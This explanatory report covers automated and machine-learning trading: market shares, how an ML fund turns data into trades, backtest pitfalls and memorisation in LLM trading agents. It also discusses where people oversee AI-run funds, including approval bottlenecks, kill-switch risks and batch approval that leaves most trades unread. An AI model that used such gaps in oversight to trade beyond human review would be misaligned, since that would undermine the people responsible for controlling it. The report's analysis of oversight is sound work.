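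Index funds' share of the market also depends on the denominator. In 2019, index funds holding US shares overtook active ones, with $4.271 trillion against $4.246 trillion, but InvestmentNews' *Passive investing hasn't taken over the world* put the index funds' holdings at only 12% of all publicly traded US shares.

But 19% understates total index investing, because many pension funds and other institutions track an index without buying a fund. A review by the investment firm Apollo (2024) describes how Chinco and Sammon included them. Index trackers buy a newly added company's shares almost entirely at the close on the day of the index change, so Chinco and Sammon estimated how much trackers own by comparing the volume at that close with the number of shares in existence.

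Chinco and Sammon estimated that investors tracking five popular indexes owned 33.5% of the US market in 2021, when index funds held 16%. Trades between other investors at the same close could inflate this estimate. Another method, which can also detect "closet indexers" (funds sold as active that stay close to an index), gave 41% for 2020. If trackers still own about twice as much as index funds, their share today would be near 40%.

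### Quantitative funds' money

Estimates for quantitative funds are much weaker. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI hasn't taken over the financial markets. Yet* (2019) cited a worldwide total of $932 billion from HFR, a firm that collects data on hedge funds. The article calculated that this was equal to 1.3% of the value of the world's shares and argued that people still made most trading decisions while machines carried them out.

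The conclusion is reasonable for 2019, but the 1.3% figure is rough. Any trading that quantitative funds do in bonds, currencies and commodities makes it too high, and any leverage they use makes it too low. It also omits money invested quantitatively outside hedge funds.

Hedge funds of all kinds had $5.6 trillion by mid-2026, according to HFR figures reported in Lambert's *Hedge Fund Assets Continue Surge* (2026). HFR's main categories are based on what a fund trades and how, and quantitative funds are spread across several of them. The "equity hedge" category, which had $1.76 trillion according to HFR's *Hedge Fund Industry Asset Growth Shatters Records* (2026), includes both stock pickers and model-driven funds.

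Macro hedge funds had $821 billion at the end of March, and the quantitative trend-followers among them gained $17.75 billion in the first quarter, more than any other hedge fund sub-strategy, according to HFR (2026). Trend-followers buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, mostly through futures, so little of their money is in US shares. In 2019 The Economist put the quantitative share of the hedge fund industry at 30%, up from a quarter a decade earlier. If that share still holds, quantitative hedge funds now have about $1.7 trillion.

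### Who does the trading

The best-known figures for quantitative funds' trading come from the consultancy TABB Group. Quantitative hedge funds doubled their share of US stock trades to 27% between 2013 and 2016, just behind individual investors at 29%, according to figures cited in Axios' *Why Wall Street still needs human traders*. Michel reported that by late 2018 the funds' share was 28.7% and had passed that of individuals.

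These figures are unlikely to be shares of the whole market. If HFT firms do about half of all buying and selling, adding 27% and 29% brings the total to 106%, even without mutual funds and banks. TABB probably excluded HFT firms and market makers and counted only trading by investors. In that case, quantitative hedge funds and individuals each accounted for about 14% of all volume in 2018.

More recent numbers fit this reading, though the source is poor. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, described a chart that the Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, had shared on social media. In that chart, individual investors did 20% of US share trading in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of about 15% in the years before 2020. Funds of all kinds, including quantitative ones, did 31%.

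BeInCrypto also gives long-only mutual funds and traditional hedge funds about 15% *each*, which would leave 1% for the quantitative funds. The 15% is almost certainly a combined figure, because LendEDU, citing the Financial Times, reports that individuals now trade more than those two groups put together. The breakdown would then be:

| Group | Approximate share of US share trading, third quarter of 2025 |
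|---|---|
| Individual investors | 20% |
| Quantitative funds | 16% |
| Mutual funds and traditional hedge funds | 15% |
| Everyone else, mostly HFT firms and market makers | 49% |

By these numbers, individuals and traditional funds did about 35% of all trading, more than twice as much as quantitative funds. Among investors alone, quantitative funds did 31% of the trading (16 ÷ 51), close to TABB's figure for 2018 and about half of The Economist's 60%.

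In 2015, mutual funds and traditional hedge funds had a share of about 30%, twice what they have now. Kolanovic's figure of 10% for stock pickers, from only two years later, must therefore either be too low or cover a much narrower category than "funds run by people".

The growth of retail trading is better documented than the rest of the table. The investment bank Jefferies also put individuals at more than 20% of trading volume in 2025, and at a higher share in stocks priced under $5, according to Sherwood News (2025), whose parent company is the retail broker Robinhood. That fits Bloomberg Intelligence's 21%, but the starting share is about 10% in Bloomberg's figures and 15% in the Kobeissi chart.

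MEMX attributes part of the rise to brokers abolishing commissions in 2019. It also found that half of the 30 ETFs that individuals traded most on its exchange in 2025 were designed to double or triple a day's price movement, so much of this trading is probably short-term betting rather than the company research Kolanovic had in mind. Retail growth increases both the share of trades that people decide on and the share that programs route and fill, so whether it makes the market more automated depends on the measure.

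### How much of it is machine learning

Nobody appears to have measured how much US share trading or ownership depends on machine learning for any year up to 2026. The estimates above group funds that use fixed rules with funds that use learning models. The Economist distinguished computers that follow rules set by people from AI programs that write their own, but its 35% and 60% figures are for the first group.

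Its longer article reported that in 2019 some quantitative funds used algorithms to improve their analysis but left the choice of investments to people, while others had begun to let AI decide what to buy and sell. Sceptics quoted in the article doubted that the second approach would spread quickly. A face-recognition system can learn from an enormous number of pictures, but an investor predicting monthly returns may have only a hundred or so observations, which increases the risk that a model will mistake coincidences for real patterns.

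The International Monetary Fund looked for indirect evidence in chapter 3 of its October 2024 Global Financial Stability Report. The share of algorithmic trading patent applications with AI content rose from 19% in 2017 to more than 50% in every year from 2020. This is good evidence that firms were working on the technology, but a patent application does not show whether anyone trades with the invention, or with how much money. Many trading firms also prefer to keep their methods secret, so patents may miss some of the most important systems.

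According to the same chapter, ETFs that describe themselves as AI-driven replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share ETF took more than a year. If funds like these grew large, their share of trading would far exceed their share of ownership, as with the imaginary quantitative fund above. But ETFs that advertise AI are a small and unusual sample, and private hedge funds do not have to publish comparable figures.

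Funds where machine-learning models choose the investments owned at most 5 to 9% of US shares in 2019 and accounted for at most about 16% of trading in late 2025. These rough upper limits are the estimates for all quantitative funds. Other funds don't count because index funds need no machine learning to decide what to hold and, by definition, a person makes the final choice at a traditional fund. The true figures are probably well below the limits, because many quantitative funds still use fixed rules or simple statistics. The limits don't cover machine learning in execution and market making, for which the only upper limit is most of the market.

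A count would first have to define which funds qualify. Many funds rank shares by a formula that people wrote and let a computer adjust the weights each month to fit recent data, which is arguably a simple kind of machine learning. Others use a language model to read company reports and then apply a fixed rule to the results. Asking managers whether they use AI would not be enough, because the label attracts customers. Researchers would have to ask what the model predicts, how often it retrains, and whether its output becomes an order without anyone's approval.

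## How a machine-learning fund turns data into trades

A machine-learning fund breaks each investment decision into steps and usually gives each step its own program. Imagine a fund that follows 3,000 US shares and revises its holdings once a week. Its computers gather the week's data on Friday evening and have a list of orders ready by Monday morning:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
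| Data | Prices, company accounts, news, purchased records | A dated record of what investors could have known at each moment |
| Features | The dated record | Perhaps a few hundred numbers per share, such as its return over six months |
| Training | Past features and the returns that followed | A model |
| Forecasting | The model and this week's features | An expected return for each share |
| Portfolio construction | Forecasts, estimates of risk and cost, limits | A target holding for each share |
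| Execution | The gap between target and current holdings | Orders and completed trades |
| Monitoring and retraining | Trades, returns, new data | Alarms and, from time to time, a new model |

People can approve or block the output at several of these points. If nobody does, an error in the first step can affect the orders.

### Data and features

Many of the worst data errors involve timing. Funds judge a strategy by a backtest, a simulation of how it would have traded in the past, and the simulation is worthless if it uses information before anyone could have had it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect with a simple rule for 56 large US shares. The rule bought a share for a day after a headline reported good results or a better outlook, and bet against it after a bad headline. It earned 32.0 basis points per trade on 2026 data when Wang matched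 headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 when Wang matched them by the minute and traded at the next market opening. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, because matching by date in effect let the rule buy at 4:00 p.m. on news that came out at 4:05.

The choice of companies can also bring future information into a backtest. Wang's 56 stocks, held in equal amounts, returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, because the list consists of companies that are large today. A sound backtest draws from the companies that existed at the time, including those that later failed.

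One way to check whether future data has leaked into a model's inputs is to replace all data after a chosen day with random numbers and confirm that the inputs up to that day stay the same. Wang tested this check by planting 48 leaks. The agents traded only every fifth day, and in the 2026 runs none of the original check days fell on a trading day, so the checks missed every leak that lasted a single day. After Wang moved the checks to trading days, they caught all 48 leaks.

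Features are the numbers that a program calculates from the raw data. The program usually ranks or rescales them across all shares on each date, so that the model compares companies with one another rather than 2009 with 2021. A programmer who rescales with averages from the whole history gives the model information that wasn't available on the earlier dates. A supplier that changes how it calculates a figure without telling its customers can do similar harm, because the model will process the new numbers as if they had been calculated the old way.

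### Training and forecasting

Developers usually divide historical data into three consecutive periods, using the first to train the model, the second to choose among versions and the third to test the chosen version. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 conventional machine-learning models for large Chinese companies. They trained the models on data up to 2022, used 2023 for validation and tested from January 2024 to April 2026. All 18 models used the same nine features, calculated from prices and trading volumes.

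The CSI 300 index of Chinese shares rose 36.9% in the test period. Among eight representative models, returns ranged from 29.6% for a simple linear model to 86.6% for a neural network called SFM, and six beat the index. Returns therefore depended heavily on the choice of model, which a fund has to make before it knows the results.

Even useful forecasts are usually weak. Funds often measure forecasting skill by the information coefficient, the correlation between forecasts and the returns that follow. If forecasts and returns follow a bell curve, a coefficient of 0.02 means getting the direction right about 50.6% of the time. For example, when Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rate the tone of headlines, its ratings had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, compared with 0.005 for a score based on a list of positive and negative words.

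### Many small bets

A fund can live on such weak forecasts if it makes enough of them. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management", published in 1989, puts it this way:

information ratio = information coefficient × √(number of independent bets per year)

The information ratio is the fund's average return above its benchmark divided by the volatility of that extra return. A fund that makes 50 separate bets a week for 50 weeks makes 2,500 a year. If its skill is 0.02, its information ratio is 0.02 × √2,500 = 1.0, which is higher than most managers achieve.

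But the bets are rarely independent. If the fund buys shares in 20 banks, an unexpected change in interest rates may decide most of those bets at once, and a forecast that barely changes from one week to the next is largely the same bet again. If correlation reduces the total to the equivalent of 400 independent bets, the ratio falls to 0.02 × √400 = 0.4.

Even a very small correlation between bets can greatly reduce the effective number of independent bets. For N equal bets whose results have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ). An average correlation of just 0.002 reduces 2,500 bets to about 400. Grinold's law also assumes that the fund can act on every forecast without constraints or trading costs, so actual results should be worse than the law predicts.

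### Choosing the weights

The next program decides how much of each share to hold. The textbook answer is the mean-variance rule, which goes back to Harry Markowitz's work in 1952:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

Here μ is the list of expected returns above the risk-free rate. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each share's return varies and how each pair of shares moves together. w is the list of portfolio weights, which the fund scales up or down to reach the risk it wants. If the forecasts and the matrix are right, no other portfolio offers a higher expected return for the same risk.

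If shares are uncorrelated, each share's weight is proportional to its expected return divided by its variance. For two equally volatile, uncorrelated shares with expected returns of 2% and 1%, the rule puts twice as much money in the first. If their correlation is 0.8, the weights are instead proportional to 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 and 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. The negative weight means the fund should sell the second share short (borrow it and sell it), even though its expected return is positive, because this hedges the larger position in the first.

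Suppose the forecast for the second share rises from 1% to 1.7%. The share's weight turns positive, so the fund should buy it. Forecasts of monthly returns can easily be wrong by more than 0.7 percentage points, so small errors can produce large positions under this rule.

Risk is also hard to estimate. A matrix of risk estimates for 3,000 shares has about 4.5 million different entries, but ten years of daily returns provide only about 2,500 observations of each share. A matrix calculated directly from those returns has no inverse, so the formula cannot use it. Funds therefore build a simpler matrix from a limited number of common influences, such as industry and company size. They also pull extreme forecasts towards zero, cap each position and subtract expected trading costs.

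### Execution, monitoring and retraining

The fund subtracts its current holdings from its targets and sends the differences to execution algorithms like the pension fund's in the earlier example. Trading costs can erase the profit a forecast seemed to offer. Wang's headline ratings changed so fast that 82% of the top-ranked shares were different each day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have erased the gap in returns between the best-rated and worst-rated shares. Half the usual spread on an S&P 500 share is more than that.

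Wang's simulation estimates the price impact of a large order by multiplying the share's daily volatility by the square root of the order's fraction of daily volume, a common approximation. For a share with 2% daily volatility, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs 20 basis points, and one four times as large costs 40. Because larger orders cost more per dollar traded, a strategy that makes money with $10 million may lose money with $1 billion.

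After trading, the fund needs to check whether the model still works, but returns can take years to show this. A fund with a true information ratio of 1.0 needs about four years of results for its average excess return to be two standard errors above zero, and a fund with a ratio of 0.4 needs 25 years. Funds can also monitor quicker indicators, such as the accuracy of thousands of individual forecasts, actual trading costs compared with predicted ones, and inputs unlike any in the training data.

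Retraining adds recent data and often drops the oldest. A fund that retrains too rarely relies on patterns that may no longer be profitable because other traders have already exploited them. Retraining too often makes the fund react to noise and trade more. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that when a fund rents a language model, the developer can update it, so the version the fund tested may not be the one that is running.

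### How repeated testing produces false discoveries

Researchers at a fund may test thousands of combinations of features, models and settings, and some will look excellent by luck. The usual yardstick is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but in a one-year backtest the measured ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The more such strategies a researcher tries, the better the best one looks:

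| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one-year backtest | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five-year backtest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

These figures assume the strategies are independent. A thousand versions of one idea produce similar results, so the best of them would look less impressive. But the true number of attempts is often higher than the researcher knows, because it includes ideas that colleagues or other firms tried and dropped.

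The main defence against overfitting is to keep some data untouched until the end. This works only once, because a researcher who changes the model after seeing the result and tests it again has started to fit it to that data too. In walk-forward testing, the researcher trains the model on data up to the end of 2015 and tests it on 2016, then trains it on data up to the end of 2016 and tests it on 2017, and so on. If the model forecasts a month ahead, the researcher must leave the last month before each test out of training, because the outcomes of forecasts made in that month fall inside the test period.

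Funds can also record every strategy they try and set a higher standard for the best one. The deflated Sharpe ratio formalizes this by estimating how likely it is that a strategy's results reflect any skill, given the number of attempts, the length of the backtest and the shape of the returns. After 1,000 independent attempts, a best one-year Sharpe ratio of 3 is no evidence of skill. Many funds also want an economic reason why a pattern should exist, although people can easily invent one afterwards. The last test before full investment is to trade on paper or with a small amount of money.

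Academic work on trading agents often skips these precautions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems that researchers had tested in real or simulated trading. The researchers reported keeping training and test periods in the right order for only 50 of them, and including trading costs for only 47. Ren and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed do not report the deflated Sharpe ratio. Even rerunning the same agent adds chances of a lucky result. When Wang repeated a run and changed nothing but the random seed, the two results were on average 5.2 percentage points apart.

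### What language models do in the pipeline

Funds publish little about their systems, so most of the detail comes from academic studies. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) writes that financial institutions are experimenting with AI for research support, document analysis and investment workflows, and expects supervised assistants to be the main use in the near term.

The simplest way for a fund to use a language model is to have it score text. The fund can then feed the scores into an ordinary forecasting model alongside prices and accounts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 model 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 and asked whether each was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price. Each step up in the score went with a 0.21% higher return the next day. They also gave the model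 the first 1,000 words of companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, and asked whether the company's capital spending would rise or fall, on a five-point scale from −1 to +1.

Language models can also write the features. Ren and colleagues describe Alpha-GPT, a system that turns a researcher's idea into formulas, tests them and revises them with the researcher's feedback. People can read and backtest a formula, which makes it easier to check than a decision written in prose. But a system that can write thousands of formulas also makes it much easier to find one that does well in a backtest only by chance.

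A trading agent combines most of the steps. Xia and colleagues divide such agents into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. For Wang's agents, a program wrote a prompt after every fifth market close. The prompt contained the state of the market, the agent's current holdings, and recent returns, trading volume and up to three headlines for each of the 56 shares. The model returned a list of purchases and sales, which the program carried out at the next opening. The agent did not have to state an expected return or estimate a covariance matrix, so if such an agent loses money, its owner can't easily tell whether the forecasts were wrong or the positions were the wrong size.

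Other designs add more parts. Ren and colleagues describe FinMem, which stores past events in layers of memory that fade at different speeds, and TradingAgents, which imitates a firm, with analysts, optimistic and pessimistic researchers, a trader and a risk team. It is unclear how much the extra parts help. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) reports that splitting a decision into stages changed the results little. But Ren and colleagues cite a live comparison in which the agent's design mattered more for profit than the model inside it.

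### Models that remember the past

A backtest can overstate a language model's ability to forecast because the model's training text may include articles about what prices did during the test period. Ordinary forecasting models mostly avoid this problem.

Gao and colleagues tested Llama's recall of share price moves by giving it only a company's name and a date and asking whether the share had risen or fallen. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when news of a government loan sent the share up by as much as 318%, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. For dates in 2024, after its training data ended, it almost always answered "unknown". A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure of recall made the model's score about 32% more predictive in the headline test and 12% more predictive for earnings calls.

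In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested complete trading agents for the same problem. They ran five published designs, including FinMem and TradingAgents, on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in two six-month periods with similar market returns, one before the cutoff (April to September 2021, +13.79%) and one after it (July to December 2024, +13.35%). The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second period than in the first, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

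Li and colleagues added two tests of memory. They asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about market events in 2022 and early 2023, and average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of events. They also changed the agents' inputs, for instance by removing news or replacing prices with random ones, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

The memory tests are convincing evidence that the models had learned past prices. The trading test is weaker evidence that memory produced the profits, because it compares only two periods, and periods with equal market returns can still differ in how easy they are to trade. Running an ordinary forecasting model with no memory of the news over the same periods would have shown how much of the decline had other causes.

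The paper also overstates its result by describing the returns as collapsing to nothing, since a fall of 51% to 62% leaves much of the original Sharpe ratio. In its test on six assets from July 2024 to June 2025, after the cutoff, TradingAgents and another published agent, HedgeAgents, beat holding the asset in all six cases. The assets included Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin, so this is little evidence of skill, but it does not fit the claim that almost every such agent fails after its cutoff.

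One way to keep a model's memory of later events from inflating its test results is to train it only on text from before the test period. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this from scratch for each year. Excluding later text lowered the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on its headline scores from 3.65 to 3.20, and the ratio for another model in the same comparison fell from 1.46 to 0.86. Ren and colleagues report a ratio of 0.95 for a restricted model and 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted ones. Memory therefore inflates results by very different amounts, but a good part of the signal remains in all these cases.

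### Tests with newer models

Zhu and colleagues hid company names and dates to keep language models from trading on what they remembered. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, traded the shares in China's CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the index, a better headline result than that of *Profit Mirage*, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus led with a return of 85.3%. Zhu and colleagues then separated the effect of picking particular shares from the returns of the market and of well-known styles, such as buying recent winners. Stock picking added 0.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and reduced the returns of the other nine, in the worst case by 77.8 points. An investor could have got the market and style returns more cheaply from a fund that follows simple rules.

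Wang found similar results for US shares. Agents built on six small and mid-sized models made 91 runs through the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026. None produced a statistically significant alpha, the return that remains after subtracting what market and style exposure would have earned. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range of −4.7% to +0.1%. Each run's alpha had a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a single run could have missed real skill, but the average over all the runs makes real skill unlikely. The agents did no worse when Wang removed their headlines or gave them another company's. A simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent in 2020 and 2026.

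Wang also found that memory does not always lead to profit. GPT-5.6 Luna's recollections of individual share moves in 2022 had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, but seeing the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts. Memory mattered more around earnings announcements. Given only a company and the dates, the same model predicted the direction correctly 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% for those after it. When it could see the company's name, an agent based on Google's Gemini earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff and lost 25.5 after it.

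Other tests had mixed results. In *MemTrial* (2026), five of six models did worse after their training cutoffs than an equal split among the available assets, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents in live markets for 50 days and found that high scores on general AI tests did not mean better trading. *StockBench* (2025) tests agents on months after their training cutoffs. Most failed to beat buying and holding in its first version, according to Ren and colleagues, but most succeeded in the revised version, where buying and holding returned only 0.4%.

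*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Every night from April 2025 to January 2026, Chen and Pu had a leading US model, which they don't name, search the web and rate the shares in the Russell 1000 index of large US companies. The model rated each share before the next day's trading, so the outcome could not have been in its training data. The 20 top-rated shares, bought at the opening and replaced daily, returned about 50%, while the index returned about 26%. Their alpha was 18.4 basis points a day, and their Sharpe ratio was 2.43. Chen and Pu estimate that trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of the alpha. The lowest-rated shares performed about as well as the market, so the model showed no skill at finding losers.

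This does not directly contradict Wang's result. Chen and Pu's model chose from about 1,000 companies and could read anything on the web, while Wang's agents chose from 56 of the most closely watched companies and saw a few headlines about each. But Chen and Pu's test covered only nine months in a rising market, and the advantage shrank quickly when they included more than the top 20. Their data are compatible with a true alpha anywhere between about 4 and 33 basis points a day. At the low end, the costs they estimate would take a large part of the profit.

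## Where people intervene at AI-run funds

An AI-run fund can analyze data and make trades without anyone approving them. But people still choose the model's training data, test the model and decide how much money it may risk. Managers often say their funds have a "human in the loop", but the term is vague unless they specify which decision the human makes.

### Six points at which a person can act

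Take the imaginary fund that follows 3,000 US shares and revises its holdings every weekend. Its staff could act at any of these points:

| Point | What a person decides | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Data and goals | What the model learns from and what it should aim for | When designing a strategy |
| Model approval | Whether a tested model may trade real money | Before launch and after each major change |
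| Risk limits | How large positions, leverage and losses may become | Every few months, or after a shock |
| Trade approval | Whether a proposed trade goes ahead | Before every trade |
| Override | Whether to cut or reverse a position the model chose | When someone sees a reason |
| Shutdown | Whether the system stops trading | In an emergency |

The goal set for a fund's program affects every later trade. Suppose the program selects the portfolio with the highest expected return minus λ times its variance, where λ measures the fund's aversion to risk. A portfolio with an expected return of 10% and volatility of 20% scores 0.10 − 0.04λ, and a less risky one with 5% and 8% scores 0.05 − 0.0064λ. If λ is 1, the program selects the riskier portfolio, by 0.060 to 0.044. If λ is 3, it selects the less risky one, by 0.031 to −0.020, although the forecasts are the same. Somebody chose λ, perhaps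 years ago, and the manager who reviews the fund's orders today may not know its value.

The people who approve models usually rely on backtests, so they need to know how many versions the researchers tried. Their approval also covers only the version they saw. At Two Sigma, a large quantitative manager, an employee changed the settings of live models without permission. Suppliers create a similar problem when they update rented language models, often at short notice, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record a February discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities.

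Risk limits work at any trading speed because a person sets the number once and software can then check every order against it. But they only catch problems that person anticipated. A fund that may put at most 2% of its money in one company could still put everything in 50 banks, unless someone has also set a limit for each industry.

To override a model's decision to hold a share, a manager has to sell the share and block the model from buying it back. If the manager only sells, say on Tuesday because of a lawsuit that isn't in the model's data, the model will probably forecast the same high return on Friday evening and place an order to buy the shares back on Monday. Someone also has to decide when to remove the block.

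### In the loop, on the loop or neither

The main arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, so the fund doesn't trade if the manager is ill and has no deputy. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so trading continues even when that person is away.

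At some funds, no human takes part in trading decisions. People set the goals, approve the model and fix the limits beforehand, and they review the results afterwards, but nobody is assigned to watch trades as they happen. Someone could still shut the system down, but perhaps only the next morning, after seeing the losses.

Many funds combine different kinds of oversight. One fund might let its system make trades below $1 million and send larger ones to a manager. Another might have a committee approve each new model, then let the model trade under supervision. Both could truthfully advertise a human in the loop, but a client might misunderstand which decisions people make.

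Members of the Bank of England consortium expected human-in-the-loop arrangements to come under increasing strain as firms move AI agents from back offices to market-facing work. One member thought that errors might become so varied and hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time, not just its outputs. The minutes record members' personal opinions, not measurements or their employers' views.

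### How many trades a person can approve

US exchanges are open for six and a half hours a day, or 390 minutes. If n trades a day each need t minutes of review, the fund needs n × t ÷ 390 full-time reviewers. Ten minutes per trade is enough to read the latest news about a company and look at the main reasons for a forecast, but not much more:

| Trades a day | Time per trade for one reviewer | Reviewers needed at 10 minutes per trade |
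|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 minutes | 1 |
| 100 | 3.9 minutes | 3 |
| 1,000 | 23 seconds | 26 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 seconds | 257 |

One person can therefore review ten trades a day with time to spare, but reviewing 10,000 would take a larger staff than most hedge funds have. At 30 seconds per trade, 13 reviewers would be enough. A person can catch an order with an extra zero in that time, but software does this more reliably, and 30 seconds is too short to judge whether a forecast based on hundreds of signals makes sense.

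Decisions can also go out of date while they wait for approval. A forecast for the next month loses little value during a ten-minute review, but a market maker's quote may be stale within milliseconds, so a person could not usefully approve quotes even if there were only one a day.

The count should cover decisions, not executions. The pension fund in the earlier example made one decision to buy 500,000 shares, and its algorithm split that order into more than 2,100 trades. A manager who makes ten such decisions a day can approve every one, even though they lead to 21,000 trades, but a quantitative fund's 10,000 trades might each be a separate decision.

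The number of people needed to review a fund's trading decisions depends heavily on how the firm groups those decisions. Man Group, a London-based manager with more than $225 billion of clients' money, trades about $9 trillion a year in more than 870 markets, according to *Man Group's Forterre* (2026), a report from the futures industry's trade association, FIA. That is about $36 billion a day. If the average decision moved $1 million, which is only a guess, the firm would make 36,000 decisions a day, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take 923 people. If it made one decision per market per day, the same review would take 23 people.

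A manager can also approve all of a fund's trades as one group. The fund with 3,000 shares has the whole weekend for review, but even two eight-hour days would give one reviewer only 19 seconds per share. A sensible manager would instead check how much the fund would have in each industry, the 20 largest changes, and companies with unusual news, then approve the whole list with one click. Formally, the manager has approved every trade, but has read about only a small part of them.

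### Watching and stopping

When people supervise a trading system instead of approving each trade, the main constraint is how quickly they can react to a fault. A system that spreads 10,000 orders evenly over the trading day sends about 26 a minute. If the supervisor needs five minutes to notice a fault, understand it and act, 128 more orders go out. At $50,000 each, that is $6.4 million of unwanted trading, which a large fund could probably undo cheaply. A fault that made the system send 1,000 orders a second would produce 300,000 in the same five minutes. Firms therefore rely on automatic limits for the fastest errors and on people for slower ones, such as a model that has gradually stopped working.

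Stopping a system has its own risks. Suppose a fund wants to buy $10 million of one bank's shares and sell short $10 million of another's, so that it gains or loses only on the difference between their returns. After the purchase but before the short sale, someone uses the kill switch, which cancels open orders and stops new ones. The fund now has a $10 million bet on one bank. If all bank shares fall by 5%, it loses $500,000, most of which the short sale would have offset.

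Members of the Bank of England consortium gave a larger-scale example of the same problem, a kill switch that shuts off one system and blocks payments elsewhere. They also thought that AI agents could speed up decisions so much that the usual steps for escalating a problem would be too slow. Some asked whether any of this was new compared with ordinary algorithmic trading. Others answered that older systems respond to the same input in the same way every time, while AI systems may not. If supervisors can't predict what a system will do next, they have more reason to stop it early, and rerunning the same case is less likely to reveal the fault.

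### What people approve at large funds

Large managers say a good deal about how they use AI and much less about who approves a trade. This is roughly how four of them compare with Standard Signal, a one-person start-up:

| Manager | What AI does | What people decide | Does a person approve each trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater (AIA Labs) | Forecasts and chooses investments | Data, risk controls, execution | Reportedly yes, though its own descriptions don't mention it |
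| Man Group | Proposes strategies and condenses research | Which strategies to use | Not disclosed |
| D. E. Shaw | Runs tools that individual desks build | Which models staff may use, and how | Not disclosed |
| Citadel | Research and preparation | The investment case | Yes, in its stock-picking teams |
| Standard Signal | Research, decisions and execution | Training and risk limits | No |

Among the big firms, Bridgewater Associates has gone furthest in relying on machine learning. In July 2024 it started a fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning, with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients (Basak, 2024, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*). It had first tested the approach with about $100 million from its main fund, Pure Alpha. Greg Jensen, who runs the new fund, said that people would help with risk management,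 data and executing trades. Investors often asked him how the firm would stop the machine "from getting out of control".

Bridgewater's AI unit, AIA Labs, aims to build "a fully artificial investor", and its systems now manage billions of dollars, according to the firm's *AIA Labs* page. The page's risk disclosure adds that Bridgewater may use AI tools directly for investment decisions once it has determined that the use and oversight are consistent with its obligations. The disclosure describes approving a tool rather than individual trades. Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen*, a profile of its investment chief, mentions a September 2026 interview about an AI investor with "human-driven risk controls", a phrase that also fits a system that trades by itself within limits.

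Two other accounts describe people being involved much more directly in trades. Bridgewater's system has dashboards that require a portfolio manager to approve any trade it suggests, according to *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

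These accounts can all be true if the models make the forecasts and propose the portfolio, and a manager confirms it before the orders go out. Bridgewater mostly trades currencies, bonds and whole share indexes rather than the shares of thousands of companies, so it would have few enough decisions for a person to review. But Sury doesn't say where the detail about dashboards comes from, or whether it applies to the AI fund or to Pure Alpha, whose staff also use AIA's tools. It is also not public whether a manager examines each trade or approves the portfolio as a whole.

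At Man Group, the documented approval comes earlier. The firm's AI agents "can and have come up with their own independent alpha-generating ideas", its chief technology officer, Gary Collier, said at a conference covered in WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*. Committees of people vet those strategies, and an idea doesn't pass straight through to trading. Sury describes a more modest role for one Man Group system, AlphaGPT, which drafts the reasons for trades and flags oddities in unusual data before they reach the signals the firm trades on. (It is not the academic system Alpha-GPT, which turns researchers' ideas into formulas.)

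It is less clear what happens after a committee gives its approval. Given how much Man Group trades, its approved quantitative models very probably send most orders without a person confirming each one. When Antoine Forterre, the firm's finance and operating chief, spoke of "humans in the loop" in June 2026, he was referring to people who read and judge research. Agents condense information about companies into a few key questions for them, which cuts the time for this analysis by 80%, FIA reported. These people depend on the agent's choice of questions, because an analyst who no longer reads the original documents is unlikely to notice an omission.

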